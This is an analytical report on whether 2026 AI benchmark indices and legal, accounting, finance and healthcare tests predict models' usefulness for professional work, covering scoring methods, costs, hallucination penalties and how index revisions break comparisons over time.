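A company with many similar tasks can also train a cheap model for them. The investor Tunguz cites a test by the legal AI company Harvey, in which extra training raised the open-weight model Kimi 2.6's score from 11% to 15% on 100 legal tasks. Claude Opus scored 14%. The one-task difference is noise, but Kimi cost $84 and Opus cost $954. A lawyer would have had to correct most of the work from either model.

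### What companies buy

Most companies used Fable 5 sparingly. In its first month back on sale, it made up 6% of the tokens that Ramp's business customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent there, according to the payment company's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at about half the price, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. The sample leans toward technology firms, so Ramp thinks Fable 5's true share was even lower. By late August, Fable 5's share of spending had stalled, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026), and Claude Opus 5 offered nearly the same ability at half the price.

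Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that Fable 5 had shown the upper limit of what businesses will pay. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one month, when customers also had to accept Anthropic's data retention terms and had just seen the government suspend the model. Fable 5's share would also be small if companies were saving it for their hardest problems. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a team at Cursor does this and gives routine work to lighter models.

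Other companies set blunter limits. Uber capped AI spending at $1,500 per employee per month (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*). Businesses told Ramp that they had set company-wide defaults to reduce the use of top models (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*). A flat cap limits spending, but it applies equally to a trivial email and a contract worth millions.

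Even so, businesses keep buying expensive models. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7%. This mostly describes heavy users, since 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that the two companies get from Ramp's customers.

Vercel, whose gateway passes requests from applications to many models, sees a similar split. In July, Anthropic received 65% of the money spent through the gateway for 30% of the tokens, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* (2026). In May, most applications with at least a million requests used 11 or more models, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). Customers paid far more per token for back-office and recruiting work than for personal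 assistants and coding agents, which Vercel attributes to the consequences of a wrong answer.

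## Does a high index score mean that a model can do professional work?

On July 7, 2026, the week the six indices came out, Artificial Analysis also published results from Harvey LAB-AA, a test made up entirely of legal assignments. Claude Fable 5 also came first on this test. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that the model met 93.6% of the grading criteria. But it met every criterion on only 17 of the 120 assignments (14.2%). The average cost was about $18.90 per assignment.

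Both figures describe the same documents. A law firm might expect the model's work to need little checking if it saw only the first figure, or might decide not to test the model if it saw only the second.

### Why 93.6% of the criteria is only 14.2% of the assignments

Artificial Analysis based the test on the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which Harvey released in May. A model gets a short request, like one a partner might give an associate, and must produce finished legal work such as a memo. Harvey supplies a closed set of client documents with each request, and the model must work out which ones matter.

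LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one example, the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company. The model has to review eight material contracts and related paperwork, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risk to the deal, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the documents.

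LAB as a whole has more than 75,000 criteria for more than 1,200 tasks, or about 60 per task. A model that meets 93.6% of 60 criteria misses about four. If every criterion carried the same independent risk of a miss, the chance of missing none would be:

0.936⁶⁰ ≈ 0.02

That is 2%, and Fable 5 did about seven times better, so the assumption must be wrong. Misses probably cluster in certain tasks. A model that overlooks one contract fails the criterion for finding the clause, and probably also the criteria for rating its severity and recommending a next step, while another assignment has no misses. Differences in task length can also raise the share of perfect tasks. If half the tasks had 10 criteria and half had 110, the average would still be 60, but independent misses would leave about 26% of the tasks perfect, nearly all of them short.

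With this many criteria per task, a small improvement on each can make a large difference to the number of perfect assignments. Fable 5 was only 2.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on criteria but completed almost twice as many assignments:

| Model, July 2026 | Criteria met | Assignments fully completed | Cost per assignment | Cost per completed assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 14.2% | $18.90 | $133 |
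| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 7.5% | $8.20 | $109 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.0% | 7.5% | $1.30 | $17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.1% | 5.0% | $11.80 | $236 |

GLM-5.2's low cost in the last column doesn't include the cost of finding the perfect assignments, which nobody can identify in advance. A lawyer would have to review about seven of Fable 5's assignments to find one that needs no changes, and about 13 of GLM-5.2's. At a lawyer's hourly rate, that review could easily cost more than using either model. The gap between the models is also uncertain, since it is only eight assignments and Fable 5's 14.2% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

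Harvey gives no partial credit because a deal memo that catches eight of ten material risks isn't 80% useful, since one of the two it misses may sink the deal. This is a good argument about missed risks, but LAB's criteria also cover citations and formatting, which a reviewer can often fix in a minute. Harvey also later removed 17 criteria that no model could have met, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, which uses the same private assignments. If the July version included them, each in a different assignment, the highest possible score in July was about 86%.

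Rubrics may also be too lenient. Thomson Reuters (2026) points out that a model can name the right doctrine and apply it wrongly, or cite a real case that doesn't support the point. A list of pass-or-fail criteria can miss both mistakes, but an experienced attorney reading the document would probably catch them. The objection is sound, although Thomson Reuters sells a legal assistant that competes with Harvey's and was promoting its own benchmark.

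### Law after July

Artificial Analysis and Harvey addressed part of that objection in version 1.1 of the test. Harvey's studies with legal professionals had found that invented content strongly affected which documents lawyers preferred. The judges now check each document against the source files and give no credit to an assignment with a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead the reader about something substantive.

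This rule changes which models score well. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, Muse Spark 1.3 meets 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model near the top, but it scores only 8.9% because it averages 1.68 material hallucinations per assignment. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 meets slightly fewer criteria, 94.4%, but has the highest score, 20.8%, because it almost never hallucinates.

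Claude Fable 5.2 ranks 13th. It scores 7.2% and costs $39.84 per assignment, the most among the top 15 entries. At medium effort, it scores 6.4% and costs $9.67. Fable 5 scored twice as high in July, but Artificial Analysis has since changed the assignments, the judges and the scoring, so we can't tell from the two scores whether the newer model is worse at law.

Vals AI runs Harvey's assignments with its own corrected version of Harvey's software and two judges, and its headline score has no separate penalty for hallucinations. Its results from November 19 are also bad for Fable 5.2:

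| Model | Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | Vals AI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | not in the first 15 | 27.1% (1st) |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% (4th) | 23.3% (5th) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | not in the first 15 | 19.6% (8th) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% (2nd) | 16.3% (12th) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% (13th) | 5.0% (37th) |

Vals warns that its scores aren't comparable with those of LAB-AA, and the two rankings differ a lot, but Fable 5.2 is far from the best model in both. LAB-AA penalizes material hallucinations, and Fable 5.2 averages 0.75 per assignment. The penalty can't fully explain its result, because the model does no better in the version without the penalty.

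On the Legal Index, Artificial Analysis has Gemini 4 Neon first and Fable 5.2 just behind. So the same model was first on both the index and LAB, the more direct test, in July but not in November. The mismatch isn't very surprising, because the largest part of the index measures how many legal facts a model can recall without documents, while LAB provides the documents and grades how well the model uses them.

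A model can also be excellent at short legal questions and still struggle with assignments. Fable 5 leads Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a large public collection of legal reasoning tasks, with 88.56% as of October 13. One question asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The answer key gives Rule 4, but several models answered Rule 5. Fable 5 takes about nine seconds per question. The scores are so close together that Opus 4.8, second in most of the July industry indices, is 53rd with 83.57%. Gemini 3 Flash, whose tokens cost about a twentieth as much as Fable 5's, is less than two points behind Fable 5.

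Legal research lies between these extremes. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three legal products and ChatGPT with a control group of lawyers on 200 questions about US law. All four products were more accurate than the lawyers and scored within four points of each other, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Models had therefore passed lawyers at one part of the job by October 2025, but in July 2026 the best of them still left a gap in six of seven full assignments.

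### Accounting and finance

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) is the closest outside check on the finance ranking. It tested nine models on 160 private bookkeeping tasks set in ten invented companies. Mercor built the test with Ramp in July, with help from 42 accounting experts who had a median of 11 years' experience. Each company is closing its books at the end of a month. The model gets a brief request and must find the right files (7.5 per task on average), then reconcile accounts, post transactions, explain variances or calculate accruals.

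Fable 5 came first, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Muse Spark 1.1 met 52.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 51.5% and Opus 4.8 48.0%. GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met fewer. These results support Fable 5's first place in the July finance index and its lead over Opus 4.8.

It is much weaker evidence that any of them could do the job alone. Each model tried every task eight times. Fable 5 produced at least one perfect answer on 20.1% of the tasks. No model was perfect all eight times on more than 2.6% of the tasks, and 58% were never fully solved by any model.

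A model can work carefully and still miss the main problem. In one task, a law firm had paid contract attorneys $23,500 on a client's case and recorded this as an ordinary expense, when it should have recorded an asset to recover later. The model had to reconcile the ledger of such advances with the main accounts. Muse Spark 1.1 found a balance of zero in both, reported that they agreed, and corrected a small labeling error. The balances were zero because of the firm's mistake. Muse Spark 1.1 met 11 of the 24 criteria, so the criterion score alone would suggest a half-finished job rather than a reconciliation that missed the error it was supposed to find.

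Fable 5 made a similar mistake in another task when it treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 poor attempts by the three best models and found that most failures came from reasoning and none from using the software. The models usually found the right files but applied the wrong rule to them.

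Grading errors may account for part of the very low consistency figure. The AI judge recognized 97.4% of the criteria that human experts considered met. A perfect answer with 14 criteria has to pass 14 checks, so if the judge's errors were independent, it would mark a perfect answer as perfect only about 69% of the time, and eight perfect answers in a row only about 5% of the time. Real errors probably cluster on a few ambiguous criteria, which would make the effect smaller. Still, a low all-pass rate over many attempts reflects the judge's errors as well as the model's. The same applies to LAB, which has 60 criteria per assignment.

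Two of the test's design choices also lower the scores. Mercor selected tasks on which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did badly, which may put those and related models at a disadvantage. Fable 5 is related to Opus 4.8 but still came first. The models also can't ask questions, whereas a junior accountant who wasn't sure whether a donor had given permission would normally ask.

Fable 5's score depended heavily on its budget. With $1 per task, it met only 11.8% of the criteria because it ran out of tokens before finishing. With $50, it met 55.2% and spent $32.36 on average. Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2% with $1 per task, and with $50 it came within four points of Fable 5 while spending $5.25. A company with a tight limit per task would have chosen the wrong model if it had simply picked the top-ranked one.

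Mercor has since published a version with 100 tasks. The best score in *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* is 71.5%, and the most expensive model does no better than some that cost far less. Some of the rise may come from the change in tasks, but the newer grading is stricter in one respect because the judge penalizes answers that hedge by offering several alternatives.

A different model led in financial analysis. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* tests models on a junior analyst's work, such as comparing companies' inventory turnover or valuing an acquisition from public filings. On June 9, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 57.86% and Fable 5 scored 56.31%, at a higher cost. The gap is small enough that chance could explain much of it. But Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked below second place in the July finance index, so anyone relying on the index would have had no reason to try it first.

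Both models were weak in the hardest categories, financial modeling and precedents (comparing past acquisitions), where no model scored above 23%. Top scores on simple retrieval questions were above 70%. An average for "finance" therefore combines tasks that a model does fairly well with tasks that it mostly fails.

Even this grading has problems. One question was whether the health insurer Centene owed customers a rebate in 2020 or 2025. Under the rubric, the correct answer was no for both years. A model answered that the company as a whole didn't owe one but some of its state plans did, and gave figures from the filings. It lost credit and scored 60. If its figures were right, an investor might well have preferred the longer answer.

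### Healthcare

There is less outside evidence for the healthcare ranking. Fable 5 came first in June on MedScribe, a test of medical documentation, with 88.52%. Vals AI ran the model with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, but found that refusals mainly affected other tests. This is some reassurance for a clinic that wants help with notes, because the medical knowledge questions in the index were much more likely to trigger Fable 5's biology filters.

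The index is supposed to represent more than writing up a visit. Artificial Analysis also lists calculating a child's dose from measurements and a prescription, and finding comparable cases for a surgical team that encounters unexpected anatomy during an operation. None of the index's components directly tests either task, and AI models or programs do all the grading.

In Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025), physicians compared 11 models. This is closer to what a hospital wants to know, though a physician who prefers an answer hasn't necessarily established that it is correct. MedArena dates from April 2025, more than a year before Fable 5, so it can't confirm or contradict the July ranking. OpenAI's HealthBench, which Artificial Analysis runs separately from the healthcare index, uses physician-written rubrics to test the quality of answers in 5,000 health conversations. A high index score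 can't replace a clinical study of whether patients do better when their doctor uses the model.

### Freelance projects and a research group's own work

Two broader tests suggest that benchmarks sometimes understate the difference between models. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The best agent's work was at least as good as the human professional's on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports success rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

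Models have improved greatly on freelance projects. Fable 5.2 succeeds on them twice as often as Opus 5.5, although Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead on AA-Briefcase. Even so, Fable 5.2 falls short of the professional on nearly six projects out of ten. Freelance projects may also suit a model better than much salaried work, because the client has already explained the request in writing to a stranger.

Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

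On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference adds to the doubts about AA-Briefcase, whose ratings depend partly on which submission an AI judge prefers.

Epoch's staff do one kind of work and know exactly what they want from it, so their percentages won't apply to a bank. But Fable 5.2 does better than its benchmark scores suggest on freelance projects and Epoch's tasks, and worse on Harvey's legal assignments. A buyer therefore can't correct an index score by marking every model down by the same amount.

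### Which work should a test cover?

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, objects to starting from a list of occupations. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the most capable models earn a high return. On this view, a test based on the occupational taxonomy or each industry's share of the economy would devote much of its coverage to the wrong fields. Their benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading, law and finance, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

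GDPx is very hard. When it appeared on November 2, the best model scored 12%, and almost every model scored exactly zero in finance and law. Opus 5.5 was the best all-round model. Kan and colleagues also consider GDPval badly out of date, because OpenAI designed it before agents were very useful.

People spend much of their working time on routine tasks, so a test that weights abilities by how often work requires them will give a lot of credit for things that every good model can already do. Such a test may stop distinguishing the leading models while they still differ a great deal on the hardest and best-paid work.

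Most of the disagreement comes from a difference in purpose, though. Kan and colleagues want to track the most advanced models, while a hospital administrator or an insurer wants to know which model to buy. A benchmark that leaves out insurance doesn't help the insurer, however well it predicts AI revenue, and a benchmark on which every model scores zero doesn't help a law firm choose. Harvey's assignments are also hard, but models still get different scores on them, and the criteria show roughly how much of the work is missing.

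O\*NET also has the advantage that nobody compiled it to make AI models look good or bad. A benchmark maker that picks fields by expected revenue has to guess where the revenue will be, and can easily end up choosing the fields its own customers or data partners care about. Starting from an outside list lets readers check what a benchmark covers and what it leaves out. According to *GDPval*, for instance, its tasks cover most of the work activities that O\*NET lists for 44 occupations in nine large sectors.

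The list is also limited because it describes jobs as people do them now. A company that redesigns its work around AI agents may create tasks that no occupation yet includes and eliminate some existing ones.

This dispute only partly applies to Artificial Analysis's indices, because the taxonomy affects their weights but not their questions. Someone who favors O\*NET could fairly complain that the indices follow it too little.

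### What the scores leave out

Artificial Analysis's example of advising a startup on privacy law begins with asking the client clarifying questions, but no component of the Legal Index includes a client who could answer them. In practice, clients leave things out, misremember dates and ask for something other than what they need, and a lawyer who notices can save the case. A test that supplies the facts doesn't measure this skill, so a model could get full marks and still write an excellent memo on the wrong facts for a real client.

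Professional work can also involve far more material than the benchmarks do. One of the sample workflows involves a production of 200,000 documents that arrives ten days before trial. AA-Briefcase has nearly 2,000 files across its projects, and the tasks in GDP.pdf average about 46 pages. A model that handles 46 pages well may lose track of a case a thousand times that size, or it may cope well with good search software, and we can't tell which from the index.

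People remain responsible for the work a model does. If a model releases a donor's restricted money by mistake, the charity and its accountant have to answer for it, so someone competent has to check the work before they sign. The cost per task includes neither the time this takes nor the cost of insurance. Confidentiality can also rule a model out, however good its work is, and Fable 5's 30-day retention of prompts might do so.

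Law and accounting rules also vary by place. The general tests behind the indices are mostly English text, and Artificial Analysis measures speech and other languages separately. Among the outside checks, VLAIR used questions about US law, and every company in APEX-Accounting follows American accounting rules. A German tax adviser would learn from these results that Fable 5 was a strong model in July 2026, but would still have to test it on German tax returns.

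## Did the July ranking survive new models and revised tests?

Claude Fable 5 lost first place on the general Intelligence Index on July 24, 2026, about two weeks after the six industry indices came out. Newer models have since replaced it at the top of the industry indices too, and Artificial Analysis has changed the tests and weights behind all of them.

Comparing different models under one version of an index shows the effect of new models. Comparing one model's scores under different versions shows the effect of new tests. The general index has the fullest record for both:

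| Date | Version | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | 4.0 | 65 | – | – | – |
| July 24 | 4.1 | 60 | 59 | 61 | – |
| September 1 | 4.1.1 | 62 | 61 | 63 | 66 |
| September 7 | 4.3 | 50 | 47 | 51 | 53 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 at its launch in June and gave its successor, Fable 5.1, only 53 in September. The apparent 12-point decline comes entirely from changes to the tests. Fable 5.1 is the stronger model and scored higher than Fable 5 in both September rows.

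### New models, from July to November

OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and Moonshot AI all released strong models between July 8 and July 16. By July 17, GPT-5.6 Sol was one point behind Fable 5 and cost $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis. Fable 5's one-point lead over Sol cost an extra $1.71 per task, whereas its lead over GPT-5.5 had cost about $0.35 per point. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 at $0.94 per task and came second on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects. Because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, its release narrowed the gap between Fable 5 and the best model a company could run itself from nine points to three.

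Claude Opus 5 then passed Fable 5, by 61 points to 60. Artificial Analysis called the two "effectively tied", but Opus 5 cost $2.03 per task, 26% less than Fable 5. Opus 5 also had a clear lead on office work. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports AA-Briefcase ratings of 1720 for Opus 5 and 1574 for Fable 5, a gap at which the higher-rated model wins about 70% of comparisons. Opus 5 cost $17.79 per AA-Briefcase task, and Fable 5 cost $22.30.

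Fable 5 still recalled more facts than Opus 5. The July 24 announcements include no industry scores, so Fable 5 may have kept some of its six first places for longer, most likely in fields such as law and economics, where factual recall had a large weight.

Fable 5 led the Intelligence Index for 45 days, and a short lead is normal. On a similar index from Epoch AI, GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months.

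Fable 5.1 took first place back on September 1. Anthropic had cut the price of reading from the cache from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens and left its other token prices unchanged. Even so, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that a task cost $3.76, 20% more than with Fable 5, because the new model produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) describes the same pattern across the market. Token prices kept falling, but reasoning models used more and more tokens, and the price of a completed task stopped going down.

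Fable 5.1 didn't stay alone at the top for long either. On September 7, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched its score of 53 at less than half the cost per task ($3.26 versus $7.63). Claude Opus 5.5 was first by September 22, according to the headlines in Artificial Analysis' *Articles*, and Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November. Although Fable 5 lost its lead, an Anthropic model has led or tied for first on the general index since June.

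### The latest leaders in the six fields

The dates in this table matter, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon followed about a week later.

| Index | Leader | Best other model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance & Accounting | Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2, 65 each | 63 or less | Early December |
| Legal | Gemini 4 Neon, 64 | Claude Fable 5.2, 63 | Early December |
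| Engineering | Claude Fable 5.2, 73 | 70 or less | November 21 |
| Economics | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 | 63 or less | November 18 |
| Strategy & Ops | Claude Opus 5.5, 61 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 58 | October 28 |
| Healthcare & Medical | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 54 | October 28 |

Google has therefore narrowly ended Anthropic's sweep. Artificial Analysis puts Neon one point ahead in law in its displayed scores and shows a tie in its *Finance & Accounting Index*. Anthropic's lead looks more solid in engineering, where three settings of Fable 5.2 take the first three places. The economics result dates from the day Artificial Analysis announced its results for Neon, so it may not include Neon yet. If it doesn't, the lead over other companies' models could be smaller than it looks.

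The last two rows are probably out of date. Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *Strategy & Ops Index* and healthcare page before either of the November models existed. The Strategy & Ops Index is more likely to have a new leader, because 35% of it comes from AutomationBench-AA, which tests office tasks in simulated business software. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result on that test in October, at 78%. If Neon, also a Google model, does as well on it, Neon could well lead the index.

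Artificial Analysis plots the current cost per task for each industry on a chart. For the general index, Artificial Analysis also published exact figures on October 27:

| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 55 | $1.27 |

Fable 5.1 cost $13.04 on the same tasks, and by November Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54. The model names have all changed since July, but the best model still costs buyers several times as much as one that scores only a few points lower.

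### How the weights changed

Artificial Analysis announced version 1.1 of its industry indices on September 14. It may have started revising them earlier, because on August 5 the list on its site already marked Strategy & Ops as "Updated".

The company's methodology page no longer shows July's weights, only the current ones. In September, version 1.1 probably replaced 𝜏³-Banking, a test of customer service at a simulated bank, with AutomationBench-AA in four industry indices. The general index made the same replacement on September 7, and a week later AutomationBench-AA was part of those four indices. 𝜏³-Banking also fits the company's August description of Strategy & Ops as covering "customer interaction".

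The next revision is easier to follow. Artificial Analysis listed the September weights in a version of its methodology from the day after the announcement, and the November weights in its *Capability Indexes Methodology*.

| Index | Lost weight | Gained weight |
|---|---|---|
| Finance & Accounting | Business knowledge, 30% to 25%; reasoning, 20% to 15% | Non-hallucination, 5% to 15% |
| Strategy & Ops | Business knowledge, 30% to 25%; office projects, 35% to 30% | Business software, 30% to 35%; non-hallucination, 0% to 5% |
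| Legal | Legal knowledge, 35% to 30% | Non-hallucination, 10% to 15% |
| Healthcare & Medical | Health knowledge, 30% to 25% | Business software, 10% to 15% |
| Engineering | Engineering knowledge, 35% to 30%; reasoning, 30% to 20%; office projects, 20% to 15% | Science, 0% to 20% |
| Economics | Economics knowledge, 35% to 30%; reasoning, 35% to 25% | Office projects, 25% to 30%; long documents, 5% to 15% |

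The new weights were in place by October 28, the day after version 5 of the general index appeared. The company also dropped GDPval-AA, so all the weight for office projects now goes to AA-Briefcase. Engineering's science component includes one new test, Terminal-Bench-Science. Its physics test, CritPt, previously counted toward reasoning.

The weight on factual recall fell by five percentage points in every field, while the weight on avoiding false answers rose in three. This disadvantages models that recall many facts but guess when they lack the answer, as the Fable models generally do.

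Take two invented models that both score 60 on everything except non-hallucination, where Model A scores 80 and Model B scores 20. Their scores on the Finance & Accounting Index would be:

| | September weights | November weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 61 | 63 |
| Model B | 58 | 54 |
| **Gap** | **3** | **9** |

Neither model has changed, but Model A has gained 2 points and Model B has lost 4, so the gap has grown from 3 points to 9. A finance department that considered the models tied in September might rule out Model B in November.

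A difference of 60 points on non-hallucination is unusual among leading models, but smaller differences matter too. In September, Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the AA-Omniscience questions right, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate was 72.6% instead of 63.6%. With September's finance weights, the gain in accuracy and the rise in hallucination almost cancel out, leaving Fable 5.1 ahead by 0.1 points. With November's weights, Fable 5.1 would be 0.9 points behind on these two components. (The calculation uses the results for all subjects, because the finance index counts only the business questions and the company didn't give separate figures for them.)

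### Why old and new scores don't mix

According to Artificial Analysis, Opus 5.5 led the healthcare index with 61 points on September 26 and with 58 a month later. A hospital comparing the two scores might conclude that the model had become worse at medicine.

Most of that drop must come from changes to the tests, because the new weights can't explain much of it. Between those dates, the company removed GDPval-AA from the index and replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond. Only five percentage points of weight moved, from health knowledge to business software, so Opus 5.5 would have to score 60 points lower on business software than on health knowledge to lose three points from the reweighting.

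Correcting for a revision by shifting every model's old score by the same amount doesn't work well, because a revision can change models' scores by different amounts. On the general index, Fable 5 and Opus 5 each lost 12 points between September 1 and September 7, while Fable 5.1 lost 13 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 14. Adjusting Sol's old score by Fable 5's change would have given 49, but Sol scored 47. That two-point error is larger than the gap between Sol and Fable 5 in July.

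Some conclusions depend even more on the version, including how much capability someone would give up by choosing an open-weight model over a proprietary one. In version 4.3, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader of the general index. In version 5, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind, but its developer hadn't yet released the weights. The best model that a company could download was 26 points behind.

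The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest reasoning effort settings also grew, from 10 points in version 4.3 to 20 points in version 5. A company that had chosen the lowest setting because it scored only 10 points lower would need to reconsider, at least if its own work resembles the newer, harder tests.

Costs from different dates aren't comparable either. Fable 5.1's cost per task rose from $3.76 on September 1 to $7.63 on September 7 and $13.04 in late October. The tasks had become longer, while its token prices hadn't risen. The ratio between two models' costs seems steadier. Fable 5.1 cost 2.3 times as much as GPT-6 Astra in September and 2.1 times as much in October, although both models' costs rose by more than 70%.

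Even small revisions to a test can invalidate comparisons between old and new scores. In November the company updated its Endpoint Accuracy Index, which checks how faithfully providers run the same open-weight model. It corrected the answers to two questions in one component and changed the model that grades that component. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) warns that the component's raw scores are "not directly comparable" with the old ones. The changes to the industry indices were much larger than these.

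A revision can preserve the ranking and still change the size of the gaps between models. Zhu used thousands of benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI prices were falling after adjusting for model quality, and found a rate of 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks that models might have seen in training hardly affected the order of the models (the correlation was 0.998), but it changed the estimated rate by 0.49 log points a year. A stable ranking may be enough for a buyer who only wants to know which model is best, but deciding whether that model is worth three times the price requires accurate gaps.

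### Why the company keeps revising

The most basic reason is that models outgrow the tests. Stanford HAI made this complaint about AI evaluations in general in its 2026 report.

One example is Terminal-Bench, which tests technical work on a command line. In July, Opus 5 scored 89% on version 2.1, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. On version 4.0, which the general index adopted in September, Opus 5 scored 49.0% and Sol 39.9%. Sol's effort setting differed slightly between the two comparisons, but that is unlikely to explain a nine-point gap. The older test was probably too easy to reveal the difference.

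The company had already made a similar change in January, when it replaced several knowledge tests with harder business tasks, as *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes. In September it removed GPQA Diamond for the same reason.

The other main concern is that laboratories can game a test by training on its published questions, so the company has been moving weight to private ones. It doubled the private share of the general index to 40% on September 4 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), then raised it to 45% three days later and to 60% with version 5. In the November weights, tests with private questions or answers make up 95% of Strategy & Ops, 90% of Healthcare & Medical, 80% of Finance & Accounting, 75% of Legal and 60% of Economics. These shares rose partly because the company dropped GDPval-AA, whose assignments are public.

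Some revisions simply fix mistakes. The August update, for example, corrected errors in how 𝜏³-Banking scored some attempts, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

These are good reasons, and an index that never changed would soon be useless for choosing between the best models. The company also knows that revisions have drawbacks. It wrote in September that it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the general index stable while laboratories were releasing major models, but it then published three new versions in less than eight weeks.

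### What buyers lose

A company might use only models that score at least 50 points in Strategy & Ops, or chart its suppliers' progress each quarter. A revision to the index can invalidate both the threshold and the chart, even if the models haven't changed. The company can still compare its current model with a new one if both have scores in the latest version, but older models don't always get new scores.

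Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress, used the Intelligence Index until November 2026. It then switched to Epoch AI's index because version 5 of the Intelligence Index had re-scored only the newest models, which left the chart unable to show progress since 2023.

Buyers who saved a model's component scores along with its index score can rebuild part of the record by applying the new weights to the old results, or the old weights to the new ones, as long as the tests haven't changed. This would have worked for the change in the finance weights, but not for the move from Humanity's Last Exam to HLE-Diamond.

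Recording the version also helps. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka does this in an online gallery of model designs, where he notes that the profiles of models' strengths use the category weights from version 5.0. Without that label, a reader might compare a score of 50 from July with a score of 50 from September and think the two models were equally good.

### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index together with version 5 of the general index. It describes the Progress Index as "one scale that stays consistent over time", so that people can compare models released years apart. The Progress Index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that is used to make grades comparable when students sit different exams.

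The method estimates two things at once, how able each model is and how hard each test is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the approach behind Epoch AI's index, puts both on a single numerical scale. A common formula for the expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Artificial Analysis may use a somewhat different formula, but the principle is the same.

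In this invented example, *a* is 1 for both tests and the old test has a difficulty of 0:

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 50% | – | 0 |
| 2025 model | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| 2026 model | – | 50% | 3 |

The 2024 and 2026 models both scored 50%, but on different tests. They can be compared through the 2025 model, which took both tests. It scored 88% on the old test, which gives it an ability of 2. It scored 27% on the new test, and a model with that ability would get that score if the test's difficulty were 3. The 2026 model scored 50% on the new test, so its ability is 3, three units above the 2024 model's.

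The estimate depends on the linking models, which took both tests. If the 2025 model had seen some of the old test's questions in training, its 88% would be too high. The method would then overestimate its ability, the difficulty of the new test, and the ability of the 2026 model. Using many linking models and many tests reduces this risk.

Globaia notes that Epoch AI recalculates its whole index when it adds models and tests, which can shift older scores by a few points. Scores on the Progress Index could shift too, because new results can change the estimated difficulty of an old test. But the shift should be much smaller than the 12 to 14 points that models lost on the Intelligence Index in the first week of September.

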